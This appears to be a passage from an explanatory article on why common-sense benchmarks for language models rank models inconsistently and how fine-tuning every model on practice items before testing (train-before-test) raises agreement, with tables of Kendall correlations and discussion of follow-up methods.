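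Suppose model A is truly one point better than model B on both SIQA and PIQA. With independent errors, SIQA puts A ahead about 73% of the time and PIQA about 78%, so the two tests give the same order only 63% of the time, even though A is better on both. *STRABLE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for machine learning on tables of data, derives the general rule that the expected disagreement between two benchmarks shrinks exponentially as they get longer, at a rate set by the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart.

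Item noise does not explain most of the disagreement in a varied set of models. When Zhang and colleagues treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, average agreement across their benchmarks rose only from 0.52 to 0.58. Leaving out benchmarks with fewer than 2,000 test items made almost no difference. Unequal preparation for the tests is one possible explanation for the rest.

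### Training every model for the test first

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that a language model can outscore an equally capable one because its training text included more questions of the type used in the test. They call this training on the test task, and it can happen even if the developer copied no test items. Their remedy is to give every model the same practice on that type of question before the test.

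Zhang and colleagues applied this remedy, *train-before-test*, to all 61 models. For each benchmark, they

1. fine-tuned every model on the benchmark's own practice items for five passes, adjusting only a small set of added parameters,
2. repeated this with three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation items, and
3. ranked the resulting models on the test items.

This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. The table compares agreement before and after the training.

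| Tests | τ before training | τ after training |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag and PIQA | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| HellaSwag and SIQA | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| PIQA and SIQA | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| SIQA and MathQA | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| SIQA and CommonsenseQA | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Average of all 276 pairs | 0.52 | 0.76 |

After fine-tuning, PIQA and SIQA disagree about roughly 8.5% of model pairs instead of 17.5%. This is good evidence that they had disagreed partly because some models were better prepared for one test than for the other. Giving the models five solved examples instead of fine-tuning them had a smaller effect, raising the average for all the benchmarks to 0.61.

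Agreement rose after training for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests, and both exceptions include SIQA. SIQA's ranking of the models was closer to those of MathQA and CommonsenseQA before training, but closer to those of HellaSwag and PIQA afterward. One possible explanation is that some models initially had more experience with short explicit questions, which helped them on SIQA, MathQA and CommonsenseQA. Equal practice would remove that advantage and leave SIQA closer to the other tests of everyday situations. Zhang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

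Greater agreement among the tests does not prove that they measure common sense better. Fine-tuning can also teach models a test's artifacts. The models might then all exploit the same clues, and those that learn fastest would score highest on every test.

Another result makes it unlikely that fine-tuning created the new order. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia text from 2025 before any fine-tuning. They left out the Gemma models because the software measured them unreliably. Among models without instruction tuning, the ranking on this measure had a Kendall correlation of 0.91 with the HellaSwag ranking after fine-tuning, 0.93 with the PIQA ranking and 0.89 with the SIQA ranking. For instruction-tuned models, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.62, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while improving their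 answers.

Untuned models rank in almost the same order on predicting encyclopedia articles as they do on the common-sense tests after fine-tuning. Since predicting an article requires little of the social reasoning that SIQA tests, the fine-tuned scores seem to reflect a general quality that the models already had. After fine-tuning, the first principal component explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Zhang and colleagues call this quality a model's "potential" and recommend comparing models after fine-tuning when choosing one to adapt further. They accept that ordinary testing is still the right way to judge a model that people will use as it is.

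The method needs a training set, which many newer benchmarks lack, and access to the model's parameters, which some companies do not provide. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, remove the need for a training set. They first train a model on a single solved example to teach it the format. The model then answers each benchmark question several times, and the training rewards it for agreeing with its most common answer. This training brought the rankings on two mathematics tests closer together, much as fine-tuning had. It also removed most of the lead that specially trained mathematics models had over the models they came from.

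Wang and Heckel did not try the three common-sense tests. The benefit there would probably be smaller, because all three come with practice items. Rewarding the most common answer would also be risky on SIQA, because it could make a model more certain of an answer to an ambiguous item that is wrong according to the answer key.

*Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 conference paper, treats benchmarking as a game between developers who can train specifically for the test. It proves that this game has no stable outcome under ordinary benchmarks. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test gives a single stable outcome in which models rank by their underlying quality. The proof is about developers' strategies, so it does not show whether that quality is common sense.

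Preparing models equally does not make similar ones easy to rank. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it raised average agreement across the 24 benchmarks only from 0.19 to 0.28. Two model families show that the gain depends on how much the models differ. Average agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.88 for the eight Pythia models, which trained on the same amount of text but range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It rose only from 0.25 to 0.30 for the seven Yi models, which all have 6 or 9 billion parameters and needed similar amounts of computing to train.
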